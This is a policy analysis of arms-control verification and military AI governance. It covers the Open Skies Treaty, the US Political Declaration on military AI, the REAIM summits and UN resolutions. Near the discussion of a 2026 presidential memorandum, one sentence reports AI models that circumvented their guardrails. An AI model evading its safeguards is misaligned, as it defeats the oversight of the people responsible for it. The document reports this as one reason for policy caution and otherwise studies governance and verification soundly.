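The U.S. Department of Defense said in its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Flight Over Ukraine* that the flight was timed "to reaffirm U.S. commitment to Ukraine and other partner nations". The flight was therefore at least as much a show of support as a search for information. It went over Ukraine, which had asked for help, and not over Russia, whose forces had caused the alarm. The observers could give seven governments the same record of events on the Ukrainian side, which would have been useful if Russia had accused Ukraine of preparing an attack.

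Under the ordinary quotas, Western states flew 22 missions over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July 2014, according to Richter. The flights let governments without satellites see part of the crisis for themselves, but did not stop Russia from intervening in eastern Ukraine.

### Disputes over access

The dispute that grounded the 2018 flights began over a minor rule that observers must stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of any country that is not a member. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, and from 2010 it applied the rule to its border with them. Georgia is a member and regards both regions as its own, so it could not accept the restriction without appearing to accept their independence. In 2012 it closed its airspace to Russian observation flights.

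Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia offered in 2018 to lift its restriction if Georgia let Russian flights back in, but the two had not agreed by the end of 2020. The restriction hardly affected observation, because cameras could see into the strip from outside. The two countries were arguing over sovereignty, and because the commission works by consensus, their dispute stopped regular flights for every member.

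Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, was the subject of another dispute. In 2014 a Polish aircraft spent several hours flying back and forth over it. Russia said this had disrupted the region's only international airport, according to the Arms Control Association, and it limited later flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States said covering the whole territory required about twice that distance. The Heritage Foundation (2020) acknowledged that observers could still fly over any point in Kaliningrad, but not over all of it on one mission. Returning for the rest would use another flight from their quota.

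Russia had a plausible complaint about flights over Kaliningrad, but it had no right to limit their length on its own. The treaty already set short maximum flight distances for some other small territories, such as 250 kilometres over the Faroe Islands, so members could have agreed on a similar figure for Kaliningrad. Richter judges that the Russian limit did not defeat the treaty's purpose, but that members may change the treaty's rules only by agreement. The United States retaliated by restricting flights over the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and missile interceptors in Alaska. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that US observation aircraft could use.

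Russia's refusal in September 2019 bore more directly on the treaty's purpose. Russia rejected the part of a planned US-Canadian flight that would have crossed central Siberia during Tsentr, a large Russian exercise. It cited flight safety and said it had offered another slot, which the United States turned down. Even if the safety concern was genuine, the flights lose much of their value if the host can choose when observers see an exercise.

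Some disputes over the treaty eased. Russia lifted a minimum altitude for flights over Chechnya in 2016, and in February 2020 it let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, only slightly more than its limit there. By then the Trump administration was already preparing to leave the treaty.

### Two withdrawals

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and it left on 22 November after the required six months' notice. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russian violations and said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. According to the Arms Control Association, he also alleged that Moscow appeared to use images from the flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Supporters of withdrawal added that US satellites took better pictures.

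The targeting charge was the weakest of these arguments. Russian aircraft over the United States carried American monitors, and their cameras produced images no sharper than those from commercial satellites. Some US military and intelligence officials worried that better cameras would help Russia fill gaps in its satellite coverage, so the flights may have had some intelligence value for Moscow. But in 2019 the United States flew 18 missions over Russia, while Russia flew seven over the United States, so it seems unlikely that Russia was gaining more from the flights than the United States was.

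The United States responded inconsistently to Russia's violations. Russia imposed its restrictions in 2010 and 2014, but Davis notes that the State Department did not formally find it in violation in its public reports until 2018. The United States also never claimed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to let it suspend the treaty at once.

The point about satellites was correct for the United States but not for most of its allies. CSIS's *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty* warned that US withdrawal was unlikely to improve Russia's behaviour, would reduce the intelligence available to allies and could divide NATO. Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers pointed out that Russia could still observe US forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

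Russia also found the new situation unequal, because it could no longer photograph American territory, while US allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the images to Washington. In late 2020 it demanded a legally binding promise from the remaining members to keep the data among themselves. It also wanted written confirmation that it could fly over US bases in Europe. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered further talks.

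Russia announced its own withdrawal on 15 January 2021. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the US decision to withdraw, but in May his administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin, citing Russia's failure to return to compliance. *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (Isachenkov, 2021) reports that Putin signed the exit law on 7 June. Russia left that December, when its troops were again gathering near Ukraine. Satellites could still photograph them, but other governments had lost the right to fly over and take photographs with Russia's participation.

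The treaty still exists, and the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members. Of these, 28 belong to NATO, and the others are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Karimkhanov (2025), in *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*, reports that members discussed better procedures and technical standards for the flights. Members also continue to plan flights. Romania was to lead one over Bosnia in September 2026 with the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*. Such flights keep crews in practice and procedures working, but they no longer cover the armed forces of the United States and Russia, which were the treaty's main concern.

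### What aircraft could and could not see of military AI

Because the treaty is legally binding, the other members got six months' warning and a conference before each exit, but it could not make the United States or Russia stay. When one left, the treaty became a much worse deal for the other. A similar treaty on AI would depend at least as heavily on the United States and China. If either left, the other would be opening its sites to inspection without being able to inspect its main rival's.

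AI changes so quickly that a treaty on it would have to adapt much faster than Open Skies did. Open Skies took ten years to enter into force, and its text specifies black-and-white film and magnetic tape. Members could approve new equipment, but only by consensus, and the United States held up approval of Russia's digital cameras in 2013 and again in 2018.

The other difficulty is that Open Skies flights observed large objects that usually stand outdoors. Some of what military AI needs fits that description. A large data centre is easy to photograph, as are its cooling equipment, its backup generators, any new construction, and the substations and power lines that supply it. An analyst could use the photographs to estimate how much electricity the site can draw, and therefore roughly how much computing it could do. An infrared scanner might help show whether the site is running. Regular flights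 could therefore reveal that a country was rapidly expanding its computing capacity.

Aerial photographs could not show what a data center's computing capacity was for. The same building could be used to run a commercial chatbot in the morning and plan air strikes in the afternoon, with no change visible from above. The photographs also could not show which chips were inside, and newer chips can do far more work with the same electricity.

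Observation flights can reveal only part of a country's drone stocks. A drone with a 15-metre wingspan is easy to see on an airfield. But a small quadcopter may be little wider than the 30 centimetres that the cameras can resolve, and an army can store thousands of them in an ordinary warehouse. Even with a perfect count, observers would learn little about how well the drones find targets or how far they act without an operator. A software update can change both without altering the drone's appearance.

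Observation flights cannot photograph a trained AI model. The model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. These are stored as a computer file that can fit on ordinary drives. A state could train a model in a data centre that all its neighbours have photographed, then copy the file and use it in a bunker or on a ship. Observation flights had this problem before modern AI, as Richter notes that Open Skies sensors could not detect the software of targeting and guidance systems on the weapons they photographed.

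This matters especially for narrow AI. A program that finds submarines or software flaws may need much less computing than a large general model, and a state could run it in a civilian data centre among thousands of other jobs. A navy that would soon be able to find its rival's submarines might show no sign of it on land. The most useful physical clue could be the sensors that supplied the data, but many of those would be under water.

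The United States and China would also learn little from joint flights over data centres that they could not learn from their own satellites. As in Europe, the flights could be more useful to countries without satellites, and they would produce pictures that both sides accept. If a government declared its large data centres, others could use these pictures to check the list and look for sites it had left out. They would still have to go inside to learn what the computers were doing, and an inspection that confirmed a declaration could also expose secrets. Open Skies avoided much of this problem by limiting the cameras to a resolution fine enough to identify a tank but too coarse to reveal its electronics. The equivalent limit for inspecting a model is not obvious.

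## The US-led Political Declaration on military AI

A state that endorses the Political Declaration says publicly how it intends to manage its own military AI, and is then largely responsible for checking its own compliance. The Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, let governments observe each other's forces.

The United States launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Little in it was new, since the Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, under President Trump, and NATO had published similar principles in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) describes the Declaration as an international version of these texts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Washington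 was also responding to international talks in which many states had called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons, a ban it opposed.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February 2023 text of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contained twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. Under one of them, humans were to keep control of every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* led with this practice.

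By October 2023, the United States had not announced any endorsing states. A revised text followed, dated 9 November in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The table shows where the two versions differ in substance.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
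| Principles for military AI | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them, and release "appropriate information" on how |
| Senior oversight | Covers all high-consequence AI | Covers high-consequence AI, without the word "all" |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment |
| Audits | Does not specify who can audit | The state's own defence personnel can audit |
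| Switching off | Designers must build in the ability | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | Future talks should consider them | No mention |
| Protecting civilians | No mention of using AI for this | States should consider using AI for this |
| International law | Applies to AI in armed conflict | Applies to all military use of AI |

The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten practices instead of twelve. It omits the nuclear practice and moves the one on continued discussions to a separate list of pledges at the end. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the text.

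Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain that some states were reluctant to endorse the nuclear practice because they thought it legitimised nuclear weapons. That objection was to the weapons, not to human control over them. The United States kept the principle at home, where Congress wrote a version of it into the defence act for 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

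Most of the smaller changes loosened the text. Probably the most important of these weakened the measure on shutting systems down. In February, states were to design every military AI system so that they could disengage or deactivate it if it behaved in unintended ways. In November, this became an example of a safeguard that a state might choose. A few changes tightened the text, such as an addition to the measure on training that says personnel should learn to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

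### What an outsider could check

Suppose a foreign diplomat wanted to know whether an endorsing state was keeping its word.

The diplomat could find out whether the state has a legal review procedure, because some governments publish theirs. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's directive on its law of war programme, and list training and channels for reporting violations among the steps a state might take. But the diplomat could not normally read the review of a particular system, because it would describe what the system does, and so could not tell whether the state's lawyers review systems carefully or approve everything.

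A public Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The Declaration calls for senior officials to oversee only AI with "high-consequence applications" and leaves each state to decide what qualifies. If a defence ministry decided that a program recommending targets did not qualify, other governments would probably never learn of it.

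Testing is even harder to observe. States should test their systems rigorously for as long as they use them, and Steene and Jenks explain that the tests should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. To check this, an outsider would need the test results, which no state has to hand over. The measure on documentation calls for methods and data that are "transparent" and "auditable", but Steene and Jenks make clear that this applies only to a state's own defence personnel, not to outside inspectors. A related measure on bias covers only unintended bias. They point out that a military may deliberately build a preference into software that screens officers for promotion, for example to promote more people from air defence. An outsider who found a bias would not know whether it was intended, and so could not tell whether it was a breach.

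Training is the easiest measure to observe, at least for friendly states. Officers on a joint exercise would notice if their counterparts accepted every suggestion from an AI system, but a rival would not be there to see it.

The measure on defined uses is meant to keep militaries from buying AI applications and then using them for something else, according to Paul Dean, a senior US arms control official, in the State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). The measure is fairly easy to apply to a program that classifies ships on radar, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended function. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the operation to capture the former Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though the details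 remain unconfirmed. Other governments can't tell whether the Pentagon had defined a specific use for Claude in that operation, or whether its personnel kept to it.

A state could demonstrate an off switch to foreign visitors, much as states participating in the Vienna Document demonstrate new types of major weapon. The visitors would learn that operators can stop the system on display with the software it is running that day, but they would learn little about the systems in the field. The measure also does not require a person to trigger the shutdown. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket's automated self-destruct system, which they favour because it reacts faster than a human.

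### No ceiling and no data exchange

These measures all concern how a state manages its systems. They do not limit the systems' capability, how many copies a state may field, or how quickly it may develop the next system. This was deliberate. A US fact sheet quoted by Steene and Jenks lists preserving states' ability to develop and use AI responsibly among the Declaration's goals. At the summit in The Hague, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed".

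A navy could build software that finds every missile submarine its rival has at sea, and still comply with all ten measures. Its lawyers would approve the software and an admiral would oversee it. Trained operators would run a thoroughly tested system with one clearly defined purpose and an off switch. Compliance would make the software more reliable, and so more threatening to the rival.

The text also lacks the procedures of a confidence-building measure like the Vienna Document. Its closest equivalent to a data exchange is a pledge to release "appropriate information" about implementation, with no set format, deadline or list of topics, and each government decides what is appropriate. The text gives states no right to inspect one another and no procedure for asking about activity that worries them. But the endorsing states agreed to keep talking and to add further measures if they saw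 fit, so they could have filled these gaps later.

### Who endorsed it

*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun 2023) reported that the number of endorsing states rose from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 47 later that month. A Pentagon official put it at 51 the following January, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. It had reached 54 by the time the group first met in March 2024, and Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of that year. The Declaration therefore gained 22 states in less than five months but only four in the next nine, so growth had nearly stopped before President Trump returned to office.

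The group extends beyond U.S. allies. Dean said it included states from every regional group at the UN. The U.S. State Department's list of endorsers in November 2023 included Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore, alongside most of NATO. Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan were not on that list. The South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent" too.

Some reports wrongly say that China endorsed the Declaration. They confuse it with the call to action that China and other governments adopted at the same summit in The Hague. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, for example, describes the American proposal, then says that the United States and China signed "the declaration" with more than 60 other nations. Dean said in May 2024 that the endorsing states did "not include China". After the next REAIM summit, that September, the Carnegie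 Council reported that neither China nor Russia had endorsed the Declaration.

### The plenary of March 2024

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. It drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, some online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting. Of these countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

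The participants set up three working groups to implement the measures. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered the technical measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and the care that personnel should take. Austria alone led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and bias. Austria was also among the states that wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so it evidently considered the two efforts compatible.

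Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. The chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials, took delegates through the guide and answered questions. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, told Breaking Defense that the meetings were valuable because they let governments discuss their difficulties privately. This is a form of confidence-building, since officials learn how other militaries handle the same problems. But the states involved mostly had little to fear from each other, and the results are hard to judge because the meetings were private. Palayer and Bruun describe what the working groups were supposed to do but do not mention anything they published.

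### Under the Trump administration

The endorsing states were to meet again in 2025. Breaking Defense's *40 plus countries convening next week to thrash out responsible AI* (2024) reported that US officials had hoped for an open-ended series of annual conferences, each with a different host. The 2025 meeting apparently never took place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written in February 2026, reports that the process "stopped" when the administration changed in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) surveys diplomacy on military AI in 2025 and records no meeting of the endorsing states.

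The Declaration's formal status is less clear. Neither Just Security nor Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, mention a US withdrawal, and there is no sign that any other state has left. Grantland and colleagues still cited the text at its State Department web address in April 2026, but that does not show that anyone there maintains the page or updates the list of endorsers. The latest published count is from December 2024. The announcements of the November 2023 launch and the plenary had moved to an archive of Biden-era pages by the time Palayer and Bruun cited them, which is routine after a change of administration.

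American policy on military AI in 2026 has favoured speed, though not consistently. In January the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, published a strategy that would replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Just Security found that responsible AI appeared only in a subtitle, and the strategy's only general constraint was that any use must be lawful. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

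*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that in February Anthropic tried to get the Pentagon to agree not to use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its own use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The dispute was still in federal court in September. The Declaration would not have helped either side much, because it lets each government choose what it uses AI for, within the law.

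A presidential memorandum of early June was more cautious. It required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the national security agencies' AI systems, which is close to what the Declaration recommends, though it also told the agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It placed responsibility for the use of AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Declaration's implementation at the Pentagon under President Biden, saw considerable continuity with the Biden-era rules on this point, according to Fudan University. The administration has therefore kept some of the Declaration's substance as domestic policy while dropping the international work. Klare does not connect the memorandum with the Declaration. He attributes the caution to the dispute with Anthropic, to AI models that circumvented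 their guardrails and to the hacking abilities of newer models.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the Declaration care most about what militaries do in practice. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense that it was "not just a piece of paper" and that the aim was to build states' ability to meet its standards. Accidents with military AI may well have ordinary causes, such as an operator trusting a faulty recommendation or a program running in untested conditions. Better practice would make these accidents less likely even if rivals have not endorsed the Declaration. For example, more rigorous testing in the United States lowers the risk that an American drone will misidentify and attack a Chinese ship, which would endanger both countries.

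This is a good argument for the practices but a weaker one for the Declaration, because the United States already followed many of them. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias directly to the Pentagon's principles and note how closely it matches NATO's. US reviews of autonomous weapons also predate the revised text. Most NATO members, in endorsing the Declaration, agreed to rules much like those they already had.

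Defenders can answer that many endorsers were not in this position. A government that buys its AI from abroad may have no procedure for testing it and no officials who know its limits. Such states had the most to learn from the working groups, and Horowitz was proud that the list of endorsers went beyond "the usual suspects". How much they learned is unknown. Many of them probably have few advanced systems, so the reduction in risk would be small at first. The working groups also had less than a year before the administration changed.

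The absence of China and Russia is a more serious problem. The misreadings most likely to start a major war are between rivals, and the Declaration gives American and Chinese officers no shared basis for discussing military AI. Dean answered that the group remained open to any country willing to contribute, and that states had a rare chance to shape the rules for a new technology early. Norms sometimes spread from a core group to reluctant outsiders, but the core has to keep promoting them, and the United States, which wrote the Declaration, has not done so since 2025. In December 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that 167 states supported, including many endorsers of the Declaration.

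Critics also object that the declaration is not binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", mainly because the group wanted a treaty. Klare, for the Arms Control Association, warned in 2023 that a state could endorse the principles and then violate them "with impunity". Supporters can reply that states have also withdrawn from binding treaties, such as Open Skies. They can also argue that a public promise is useful because allies, legislators and journalists can quote it back to a government that breaks it.

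Citing a government's promise against it works only if others can tell that the promise has been broken. Six of the Declaration's ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", so a government accused of careless testing could always reply that it had tested appropriately. The Vienna Document is also non-binding, but it sets deadlines, so Ukraine could show exactly when Russia had failed to answer. No endorser of the Declaration could make such a clear complaint. The lack of measures specific enough to check therefore seems a bigger weakness than the lack of legal force, and the endorsing states could have written more specific measures without a treaty.

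The other endorsing states could still continue without the United States, because the text gives it no special role. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits, which smaller powers organise, could take over some of the Declaration's work in helping militaries put the measures into practice. The summits would then have to provide that help without the United States, which had supplied much of the material.

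## The REAIM summits and the UN discussions on military AI

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits to widen a debate that had centred on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part alongside governments. The summits are open to every state except Russia, which the organisers excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a short, legally non-binding text that governments may endorse. None of the texts contains a cap, but the latest has a paragraph on confidence-building measures. The Netherlands and South Korea, which co-organised the first summit, have also taken the subject to the UN, where Russia has a seat.

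### From shared concerns to working procedures

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates at the summit in The Hague in February 2023. The Call to Action that followed (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points. In most of them, the participants either recognise something or invite others to act. They invite states to develop national strategies, academics to do more research, and companies to share good practices. The closest they come to a commitment is that they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. The text doesn't mention legal reviews of weapons or confidence-building measures. A government could argue for either faster or slower adoption by citing the point that a military that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind, while one that adopts it without enough testing may cause harm by accident.

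The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), the text of the September 2024 Seoul summit, opened with the claim that AI could transform every aspect of military affairs. It encouraged legal reviews and confidence-building measures but did not describe what such measures would involve. It also included the principle that humans should keep control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States had dropped that principle from its Political Declaration ten months earlier.

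Pathways to Action, from the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, turned many of the earlier aims into tasks for a defence ministry. To keep humans accountable, as the 2023 text urged, it recommends audit trails, incident reports and a clear chain of command for operations that involve AI. It also suggests after-action reviews and digital forensics so that investigators can work out who decided what. The 2023 text said personnel should understand the systems "sufficiently", and the 2026 text adds that they should complete a structured training phase before using one in operations. Ministries should also write testing requirements into their procurement rules, link each system to the uses for which they have tested it, and name an official to coordinate this work.

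An outsider could check a few of these things, such as whether a state has named a coordinating official. But the audit trails and test results would stay inside the ministry, as they do under the Political Declaration.

The 2026 text omits the nuclear principle but mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples of advances that could outpace methods for checking that systems are safe. It recommends that states anticipate such advances but does not propose slowing them down.

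### Paragraph 23

Paragraph 23, the passage on confidence-building, invites states to take such measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" to reduce misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. It gives four examples, each with further qualifiers.

| Measure | Qualifying words | What each state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on policies, oversight, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments | "appropriate information"; "where consistent with national security" | What to share, with whom and how often |
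| Seminars, workshops and table-top exercises | "Encouraging" | Whether to hold any, and whom to invite |
| Visits to facilities or centres of excellence | "Exploring opportunities"; "where feasible and consistent with national security" | Whether to allow visits, to which sites, and what visitors see |
| Crisis communication | "Considering" | Whether to set up a channel at all |

The exercises are discussions in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, so no troops or weapons are involved.

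The Vienna Document requires a host state to invite observers, though the host may keep them out of restricted sites. Voluntary measures can still be useful, but paragraph 23 imposes no duty, so its exceptions have nothing to limit. A state that shares nothing, hosts nobody and sets up no channel has acted consistently with the text, so it never has to invoke national security or justify doing so.

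The paragraph also contains no request for data on capabilities, such as how many AI systems a state has, what they do or how well they performed in tests. The closest provision is paragraph 22, under which states should develop "shared understandings" of what AI functions and capabilities are. This could give them the common terms they would need to exchange data, but they can agree on terms without disclosing anything about their own forces.

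Suppose a state has air defence batteries near its border that can fire automatically. The neighbouring state would like to know how many there are, when a human has to approve a launch, and how often the software mistook an airliner for a bomber in testing. Under paragraph 23, the first state might send its general policy on human oversight, describe how its lawyers review new weapons, and show visiting officers around a training centre. The neighbour would learn more about the state's rules but nothing about the batteries. A crisis line would probably help most. If a battery shot down a passenger plane by mistake, the government could tell the neighbour within minutes, before the neighbour decided it was an attack.

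All four measures are meant to prevent accidents and misreading, as the paragraph's stated purpose suggests. They give a state no way to find out whether a rival is about to gain a decisive lead.

### What the Global Commission recommended

The Netherlands also launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit to advise on how to govern military AI. GC REAIM published its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), in September of that year. The governments at A Coruña took note of the report and borrowed its title phrase, but they adopted only two of its five core recommendations, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. One was to base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, and the other was to have national policies that guarantee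 human responsibility throughout a system's life.

They left out these three:

- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build up their abilities.

A state can carry out the two adopted recommendations alone. The omitted ones would require states to make commitments to one another, or at least to pay for something they share. RSIS finds none of the omissions surprising, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals and governments are wary of the cost of new institutions.

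Of the things REAIM lacks, a permanent dialogue may matter most for confidence-building. When Russia gave Ukraine an empty answer in 2021, Ukraine could take the matter to a standing forum in Vienna within days. REAIM meets for two days every year or two, each time in a different country. If a government shared misleading information about its oversight of AI, other states would have no regular meeting to question it. The lack of an expert network matters less, because Pathways to Action recommends regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts.

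### Why fewer states endorsed the 2026 text

According to Horowitz and Kahn, 35 of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit endorsed the text at the time. The number had reached 40 by 26 February, when RSIS published its commentary. By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 states. Each of the earlier texts had about 60 endorsers, so the later endorsements closed less than half of the gap.

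Neither the United States nor China is on the Spanish list. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts. Sources disagree about whether China endorsed the 2023 text, but the evidence that it did is strong. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, written a month after that text, counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* counted more than 60, including China. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* contrasted China's decision not to support the Blueprint in 2024 with its endorsement the year before.

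One explanation for the drop is timing. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. RSIS thinks the process lost momentum in those months. Relations between the United States and China were worsening, and the United States and Europe had fallen out over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

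Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington, and to a lesser extent Beijing, hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The Spanish list offers some support for this. It includes 24 NATO members but not Poland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which rely heavily on the United States for protection against Russia. But Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection, and both endorsed the text.

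UN votes are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Two months before the summit, 167 states voted for a resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. Only 26 UN members did not vote for it, so many of the 50 states that held back at A Coruña must have done so, and were evidently willing to disagree with Washington in a vote. Endorsing Pathways to Action may have been a bigger step, because a defence ministry first had to consider whether it could provide the audit trails, training and testing in the text. If so, the text's greater detail partly explains the drop, and also helps explain why ten states joined later.

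Some observers blame competition from the UN. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. That shows what the sponsors intended, but a small foreign ministry could still have decided that one process on military AI was enough.

The number of endorsements is weak evidence of how far states support limits on military AI, though RSIS also treats it as a measure of that support. Pathways to Action contains no limits, so a state that favours a treaty could decline to endorse the text because it is too weak, while a state that opposes any treaty could endorse it and give up little.

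### Three resolutions at the UN

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, and the Assembly's resolutions on military AI are recommendations. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

| Resolution | Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 | Military AI in general | First Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
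| 80/58 | Military AI in general, with talks in 2026 | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| 80/23 | AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 text, according to the United Nations. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and to share knowledge with developing countries. The United States voted for it, but a year later joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against the follow-up resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's objection that the follow-up could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. But the resolution set up a three-day informal meeting, after which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, would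 write a factual summary.

The nuclear resolution had much less support. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that the resolution demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states eliminate the weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, which implies that the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

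These votes show that the Global Commission's binding agreement has little chance for now, because the states that would have to sign it would not support even a recommendation. The votes don't show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch their weapons. Fifteen months earlier, the United States had endorsed the Blueprint, which contained a principle similar to the resolution's. The resolution went further in some ways, covering whole communications systems as well as decisions on using the weapons, and tying the demand to nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers resist.

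### The Geneva talks and what followed

The informal meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they did not reach consensus on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

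According to Just Security, most of the states present wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join. Several said the group should focus on a specific subject, such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia called the REAIM summits "destructive" and an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. It said it could accept a dialogue by consensus that included all the big powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum, although American objections had kept that body from meeting formally in 2026.

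Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might bring in Russia and the United States, since either could then block an outcome it disliked. That veto would also be a serious drawback, since Russia used the same rule to block reform of the Vienna Document. But the rule would matter less for confidence-building than for a treaty, because two neighbours can exchange information or open a crisis line without anyone else's approval.

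The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has meanwhile been building a more permanent home for work on military AI. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a study funded by South Korea and Spain, reports on the regional consultations UNIDIR held in 2025. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security during the June talks and held a global conference on AI, security and ethics over the two days after them. The centre will combine research, dialogue and training, so it offers some of what the Global Commission wanted from a permanent dialogue and an expert network, but it can't negotiate for governments or make them disclose anything.

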